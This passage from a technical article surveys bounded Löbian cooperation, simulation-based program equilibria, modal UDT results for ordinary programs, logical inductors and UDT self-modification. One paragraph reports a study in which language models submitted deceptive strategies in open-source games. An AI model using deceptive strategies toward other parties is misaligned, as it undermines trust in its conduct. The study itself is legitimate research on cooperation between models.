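5.  x                            from 1 and 4
```

Line 2 requires b to exceed a by enough characters to turn a proof of x into a proof of □[a]x → x. Line 4 requires b to be at least the length of the proof of line 3. That proof adds only a few routine steps to the proof of the assumption, so its length grows only with the number of digits in a and b, and a large enough b meets both requirements. The argument doesn't use the diagonal lemma, and only the final check in line 4 requires a proof that another proof exists.

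In the Prisoner's Dilemma, x is the statement that both players cooperate. The limited player cooperates if it finds a proof, at most b characters long, of □[a]x → x. Line 1 then holds by definition, so two such players cooperate.

But b can also be too large. Against DefectBot, x is false, so □[a]x → x is true only because x has no proof of at most a characters. PA can prove this by checking every string up to that length. If b is large enough for this check, the player finds the proof, cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0. This can't happen when proof length is unlimited, because PA, if consistent, never proves that an unlimited search fails. It can't happen to a limited FairBot either, since FairBot requires a proof that its opponent cooperates.

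The bounded form of Payor's lemma therefore makes mutual cooperation easier to prove, but a player based on it is safe only if b is large compared with the proof of line 3 and not too large compared with a. The earlier result that Payor's condition gives modal agents the same moves as FairBot doesn't hold for every choice of limits.

### Simulation instead of proof

The ε-grounded FairBot from Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent rather than searching for a proof. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* implements this program in a few lines of Python, whereas proving how an arbitrary program behaves is very difficult.

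When two of these programs meet, the innermost simulation ends with cooperation and every level above it copies that move, so both programs always cooperate. Each program starts a chain of 1/ε calls on average, or about 100 if ε is 0.01. Reducing ε makes the program slower but safer. Against DefectBot, it cooperates with probability ε and gets 1 − ε on average, while a limited FairBot gets 1.

These programs don't need a proof system or a proof short enough to find, but they need random numbers and opponents that halt when simulated. With more than two players, the simulations may never end. In a three-player game, a program might simulate both opponents, each of which would simulate two players in turn, so each call leads to 2(1 − ε) further calls on average. If the random choices are independent and ε is below 1/2, the simulations all end with probability ε/(1 − ε), which is only 1/9 when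 ε is 0.1.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) characterizes the equilibria that programs of this kind can reach, for any number of players. In one of its constructions, a random number sets the maximum depth of a program's simulations, so the calls can't continue forever. The paper's result is about which outcomes are stable when designers can choose other programs, while Critch's theorem is about which moves particular programs make, whether or not their designers would want to replace them.

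Supporters of simulation consider it more robust than proof search, and Oesterheld argues that it takes less computation. Critch and colleagues reply that proof search can be faster than mutual simulation if programs first try the statements most likely to resolve the circular reasoning between them. In the extreme case, two FairBots start with a proof that they cooperate, but someone must have found that proof beforehand, which is harder if the two programs are written differently.

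### Programs written and read by language models

Language models can take part in these games because they can read and write code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well leading open-weight and closed-weight models predict and classify the strategies of given programs. The models also submitted programs to play on their behalf, both in pairs and in evolutionary settings that compared how well different strategies spread.

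The submitted programs included payoff-maximizing, cooperative and deceptive strategies. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tracked how the models changed their programs over repeated games. They conclude that such games can be used to study cooperation between models and to steer models towards it.

These results concern the strategies that models write and recognize, so they don't test Löbian cooperation. A model can correctly predict that a program will cooperate without proving it, and two models can write cooperative programs that don't search for proofs. Cooperation in repeated games can also depend on earlier rounds, whereas FairBot cooperates in a game played once.

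As a first step towards finding the threshold in Critch's theorem, *Math for AI safety* proposes running two programs that search for proofs about each other and varying their search limits. The experimenter would choose a weak proof system and two explicit programs, then record the smallest limit k at which they cooperate. Repeating this for longer programs would show whether the required limit grows polynomially with their length.

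## Which decision and location results hold for ordinary programs

Limited FairBots cooperate only if each can find a short proof about the other's proof search. Most results about modal UDT don't need such proofs, so they carry over to programs more easily. *From halting oracles to modal logic* gives a recipe for turning universes that test what A() returns, and agents with a fixed list of oracle questions, into modal formulas. Every theorem about modal decision theories therefore applies to pairs of such agents and universes without further checks.

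Other programs can read the universe's source code, compare infinitely many payoffs, or run computations that no modal formula describes. For these, the answer depends on where each proof uses GL:

| Result for modal agents | Programs with a provability oracle | Programs with a limit on proof length |
|---|---|---|
| Every decision theory fails on some extensional problem | holds | holds |
| Some true axiom makes UDT optimal on a given extensional problem | holds | holds if the limit is high enough |
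| Consistency axioms are enough | fails | not needed if the universe halts |
| An algorithm decides whether a universe depends on its agent | fails | fails |
| No decision theory wins both V and W | holds only if the agent can't read source code | fails |

### Programs with a provability oracle

The argument about evil problems was first made for programs, where it doesn't need GL. Let T be a program that receives a universe's source code and returns an action. The evil universe for T obtains its own source code by quining, runs T on it, and then runs the player. As before, only a player that acts differently from T gets the best outcome. Unlike a modal theory, T can see from the code exactly how the universe works, but it still loses because the universe's run of T returns the same action. The argument requires only that T be deterministic and halt on this universe, and that the universe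 have access to any oracle T uses.

The proof of the optimality theorem uses GL only to express facts about PA. For a program, φ becomes a sentence of arithmetic that states what the universe returns for each constant agent. The five lines of the proof still hold, and PA+φ is sound because φ is true.

Often the agent doesn't need φ. Suppose the universe makes no oracle calls except those inside the agent, and returns b when every call to A returns k. PA can prove this by tracing the run with k in place of each call. An agent that searches in PA for the best of finitely many payoffs is therefore optimal in every such universe, including U_M, which runs a machine M before it reads the agent's action. An extra axiom is needed only when the universe itself queries the oracle about whether a search succeeds and the answer is no, because PA can't prove that an unlimited search fails.

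The theories PA+n no longer supply every axiom that such universes require. Let S be PA with all the axioms ¬□ⁿ⊥ added, and let C be the statement that S is consistent. C is true if PA is sound, but by Gödel's second theorem S doesn't prove it, so no PA+n does either. Now consider a universe in which action 2 pays 5, while action 1 pays 10 if C is true and 0 otherwise. The universe can check C with one oracle call. UDT searching in S, with action 1 first, makes these checks:

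| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Action 1 pays 10 | Fails. If S proved this, the agent would take action 1, and PA could verify that it does. S would then prove that the payoff is 10, and hence C. |
| Action 2 pays 10 | Fails. Action 2 never pays 10, so S would have to refute action 2. The agent would then take it, and S would be unsound. |
| Action 1 pays 5 | Fails for the same reason, with action 1 in place of action 2. |
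| Action 2 pays 5 | Succeeds, by the definition of the universe. |

The agent that was optimal on every provably extensional modal problem gets 5 here, although action 1 would yield 10. Adding C as an axiom corrects its choice, but the same construction then produces another failure, using the consistency of the new theory. For each universe, adding some axiom helps, but no sound theory whose axioms an algorithm can list is enough for all universes.

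Dependence also becomes undecidable again, because a universe that calls the oracle can contain a machine whose halting the oracle can't decide. The provability oracle can still determine whether PA proves that two constant agents get the same outcome, but they may get the same outcome even if PA doesn't prove it.

Whether LaVictoire's impossibility result holds for ordinary programs depends on what the agent may read. V gives the good outcome if PA proves that the agent takes action 1, and W does so if PA proves that it takes action 2. A program that can read the universe's source code can compare it with stored copies of V and W, return 1 for V and 2 for W, and get the good outcome in both. PA proves what the program returns in each case because the comparison is a finite calculation. This solution is as brittle as CliqueBot, since it would fail on a rewritten version of W. If the agent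 learns about the universe only from the oracle's answers, the impossibility proof still works, because every answer would be "yes" if PA were inconsistent.

Programs can also return infinitely many different payoffs. A search from best to worst then has no starting point, so the agent needs an explicit chicken rule, which makes it take any action that PA proves it does not take. It can still finish each search if PA proves some payoff for every action, as Benson-Tilsen assumes. Real-valued payoffs cause a further problem. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* points out that the agent's last step compares payoffs, which an oracle can do for rational numbers but not for real numbers in general.

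A halting agent must use the chicken rule to be optimal in every universe that simply looks up a payoff for each action. In outline, suppose that the agent doesn't take action a if PA proves that it won't. PA can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent doesn't take a. PA then also proves that taking a would lead to every possible payoff, so these proofs don't reveal the real one, and the agent avoids a even where a has the highest payoff.

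Nisan's agents show that reasoning by stages can also work outside GL. Each agent checks whether PA proves, for some numbers a > b, that cooperating yields a and defecting yields b. A modal formula can't quantify over payoffs this way. Nisan first proved with Löb's theorem that two such agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and later found a proof without it. The agents were already known to make the same move at stages 0 and 1, and the later proof shows that they also do so if PA+1 is consistent. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves that their moves are equal. Each agent can then derive that cooperating gives a higher payoff.

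### Programs with a limit on proof length

Easwaran, Fallenstein and Soares proved an optimality theorem for limited proof length, but it appears to be public only as an announcement by Fallenstein. Fallenstein says there that the theorem is more complicated than the modal version, but doesn't give its conditions or bounds.

A simple version is easy to prove, however. Let the agent search all PA proofs of at most N characters, from the best outcome to the worst. Suppose the universe runs the agent, and action k leads to the best available outcome b:

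```
1.  if every call to A returns k, then U returns b      ℓ characters
2.  if A() = k, then U() = b                            ℓ + c·lg N characters
```

Line 1 traces a run of the universe with a constant in place of the agent. Line 2 adds enough text to describe the agent, whose source code contains the number N. If line 2 fits into N characters, the search stops there or earlier. PA is sound, so the agent gets the outcome it has proved, which is at least as good as b. The proof doesn't trace the agent's own search, which would take far more than N characters, and it doesn't need Löb's theorem, unlike the proof that limited FairBots cooperate.

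By the stronger theorem in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, modal UDT matches any competitor whose action and outcome its theory can prove. In the same way, a limited agent matches any halting program whose whole run in the universe is short enough to trace within N, with some room to spare. But the agent has to search a number of strings that grows exponentially with N, while the competitor may need only about N steps.

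The limit also explains why the agent fails on its own evil problem. That universe runs the agent's entire search before it pays anyone, so a trace of the run doesn't fit in N characters. An agent with a much larger limit can trace the run and win. The limit on proof length plays the role of n in PA+n, and someone still has to choose it.

Predictors that search for proofs are less of an obstacle for a limited agent than for a modal one. If a program returns k, PA proves that it does by tracing the run. PA can also prove this in general:

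```
A() = k → □(A() = k)
```

The length of this proof doesn't depend on how long A takes to run, so a limited agent can find it. A modal agent has no such implication, because it can take an action without PA being able to prove it. With action 1 first in the list, and one-boxing as action 1, the results are:

| Universe with an unlimited PA predictor | Modal UDT in PA | Limited UDT in PA |
|---|---|---|
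| V | good | good |
| W | bad | good |
| Newcomb's problem | 0 or 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Fallenstein's five-and-ten problem | 5 | 5 |

In W, the limited agent first looks for a proof that if it takes action 1, PA proves that it takes action 2. If it found one, it would take action 1 and PA would have proved a falsehood. So that search fails, and the agent then finds the proof that action 2 leads to the good outcome.

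In Newcomb's problem, the same reasoning rules out a proof that two-boxing gives 1,001,000, and the agent then finds the proof that one-boxing gives 1,000,000. In the five-and-ten problem, action 1 gives 10 unless PA proves that the agent does not take it. Ruling out such a proof requires the consistency of PA, so the agent gets 10 if it searches in PA+1, whichever action it lists first.

These results require a predictor that can trace the agent's whole search. If the predictor has its own limit and stops too early, the agent may take the right action without the predictor detecting it.

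Optimality in extensional universes is less impressive for limited programs than it sounds, because if the agent's place in the universe is marked, we can run the universe with each constant action and pick the best, without any proof search. Benson-Tilsen makes a similar point about his model, where the agent could look for proofs about what other possible programs would get instead of proofs about itself. He keeps the statements about the agent itself because he wants to study agents that can recognise their own copies by logical deduction.

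### An agent that could be in any program

An agent that doesn't know which universe it is in has no marked place to fill. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner, spreads its belief over all programs but assumes a channel through which each program receives the agent's actions. Demski sketched an agent that uses the same kind of prior without the channel. It works within a time limit and searches for proofs of statements like this:

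```
if A() = a, then my expected utility is at least q
```

When time runs out, it takes the action with the highest proven q.

Lower bounds are easier to prove than exact expected values. If utilities are never negative, the agent can prove a lower bound by analysing finitely many universes and counting the rest as 0. Lower bounds also give the agent a form of the chicken rule, because if it proves that it won't take an action, it can prove that the action achieves any lower bound q.

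The weakness of the method is that it favours actions whose benefits are easy to prove. Suppose universe X has a prior probability of 1/4 and pays 10 for action 1, but the shortest proof of this takes longer than the agent has. Universe Y also has a probability of 1/4, and pays 3 for action 2, with a short proof. Everything else pays 0:

| | Proven expected utility | True expected utility |
|---|---|---|
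| Action 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Action 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The agent takes action 2. It gets at least what it proved, but it has in effect ignored X. It does the same with every universe about which it can't prove anything useful in time. There are infinitely many of these, including every U_M whose machine M runs for too long. A person might guess that X probably rewards action 1, but the agent can't act on such a guess.

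The sketch also leaves open how to assign utilities to programs, which Demski calls non-obvious. An agent that wants chocolate would need a rule for finding chocolate in the run of an arbitrary program. Proof search removes the need to locate the agent in the universe, but not the need to locate the things the agent cares about. Even with such a rule, expected values over complicated universes are often intractable, and the agent may only be able to prove bounds too weak to rank its actions.

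### Replacing proofs with probabilities

Researchers moved from provability logic to probabilities partly because provability logic offers no way to guess. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them as they compute. The definition treats these probabilities as market prices and requires that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them at bounded risk. For example, if the digits of π are hard to predict, a logical inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular late digit is 7.

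The commenter on *modal combat* who doubts that there is any deeply useful standard of optimality also says that provability logic allows less than logical inductors do. The comment shows no author or date, but it mentions logical inductors, so it dates from 2016 or later. The commenter still values modal combat as an illustration of a few basic concepts, but not as an essential part of research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Fallenstein and Soares worked. A comment on *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* calls the approach "increasingly deprecated", partly because of problems the post describes.

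One of these problems arises in matching pennies, where one player wins if the two moves match and the other wins if they differ. For any finite set of modal agents on one side, some modal agent on the other side beats them all. At each stage it plays the move that would have won at the stage before. All its opponents eventually settle on a move, so it can stop adjusting after a fixed number of stages. No equilibrium exists even if the players choose their modal agents at random, because a finite set of agents always accounts for nearly all of the probability.

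Using probabilities can solve this and keep decidability. The same post lets each agent choose among finitely many mixed strategies and test what it can prove about the other players' probabilities. It restricts the probabilities to algebraic numbers, which are roots of polynomials with integer coefficients, and the tests to polynomial inequalities. PA decides all such inequalities, so we can still compute the agents' behaviour stage by stage. Every game of this kind has an equilibrium.

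A logical inductor assigns probabilities to arbitrary mathematical statements, including statements with quantifiers and statements about any program, even those that PA never settles. These probabilities are usable long before a proof is available. But while a closed formula of GL with boxes nested d deep has its final value by stage d, no algorithm can compute how long to run a logical inductor before its probability for a given statement is within, say, 1/3 of the limit. If one could, we would know for each statement either that its limit is above 0 or that it is below 1. The statements of the first kind would then form a computable set that contains everything PA proves and nothing it refutes, and no such set exists. An agent that relies on these probabilities must therefore act on values that may still change substantially.

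Probabilities don't remove the difficulty with counterfactuals either, since the probabilistic agent in Troll Bridge still refuses to cross. Two easy ways to make it cross are to let its probabilities follow logic only loosely or to give it a separate notion of what its actions cause. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* discusses both, but looks instead for an agent that crosses while giving probability 1 to everything it has proved and 0 to everything it has refuted.

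### How probabilistic models place the agent in its universe

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study when a UDT agent would want to modify itself. Their agent has a policy π\*, which assigns an action to each possible observation. They consider two versions of UDT, both of which use the agent's original beliefs instead of updating them on the observation:

```
UDT 1.0:   π*(o) = the action a with the highest E(u | π*(o) = a)
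UDT 1.1:   π*    = the policy π with the highest E(u | π* = π)
```

Here o is an observation, and E(u | ...) is the agent's expected utility given the statement after the bar. UDT 1.0 chooses each action separately, which can lead to a worse outcome. Suppose the agent must press a green or red button on two occasions, and gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If a UDT 1.0 agent expects to press red on the other occasion, it presses red now. UDT 1.1 compares whole policies and chooses green both times.

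This model has no universe program. In the agent's beliefs, the symbol π\* stands for the agent's own policy. The statement π\*(o) = a means roughly "I do a", and the agent can suppose it is true as long as it doesn't already know what it will do. The agent is therefore connected to its universe only through the probabilities that link π\* to utility. If the universe contains a rewritten copy of the agent, nothing in the model ensures that those probabilities take the copy into account.

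The main assumption about UDT 1.1 resembles provable extensionality, but it is a condition on the agent's beliefs rather than a condition on the universe that PA must prove. The agent must expect the same utility from any two policies that have the same outward behaviour once self-modifications are taken into account. For every policy that modifies the agent, the model includes one that behaves identically without modifying it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

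Demski and colleagues consider this result unsatisfying because a single computation fixes the whole policy in advance. Under their theorem for UDT 1.0, the agent can trust its later choices without knowing what they will be. The agent must know that it follows UDT 1.0, and each self-modification may change its response to only one observation. The agent must also expect its future choice to be at least as good as the best one available. They compare this expectation to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

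Logical inductors don't yet provide beliefs that meet these conditions. An inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything, so it makes little sense for the agent to follow the commitments it would have made at the start. The agent's beliefs also change as it thinks, even without new observations, so Demski and colleagues replace observations with complete belief states. A sentence describing such a state is much longer than any sentence the inductor has assigned a probability to so far. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that handles these long sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few further conditions would make a version of UDT 1.0 work.

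Reflective oracles handle self-reference by randomising. A reflective oracle answers questions about how likely a randomised program is to produce a given output, even if that program calls the same oracle. It answers at random when any definite answer would make itself false. An agent with such an oracle can reason about an environment that contains other agents as powerful as itself. In the usual versions, however, the environment receives the agent's action through a marked input, as in AIXI. To find unmarked copies of itself, the agent would also have to suppose that its program returns a particular action and reason from there. It is unclear whether a reflective oracle makes this easier than a halting oracle does.
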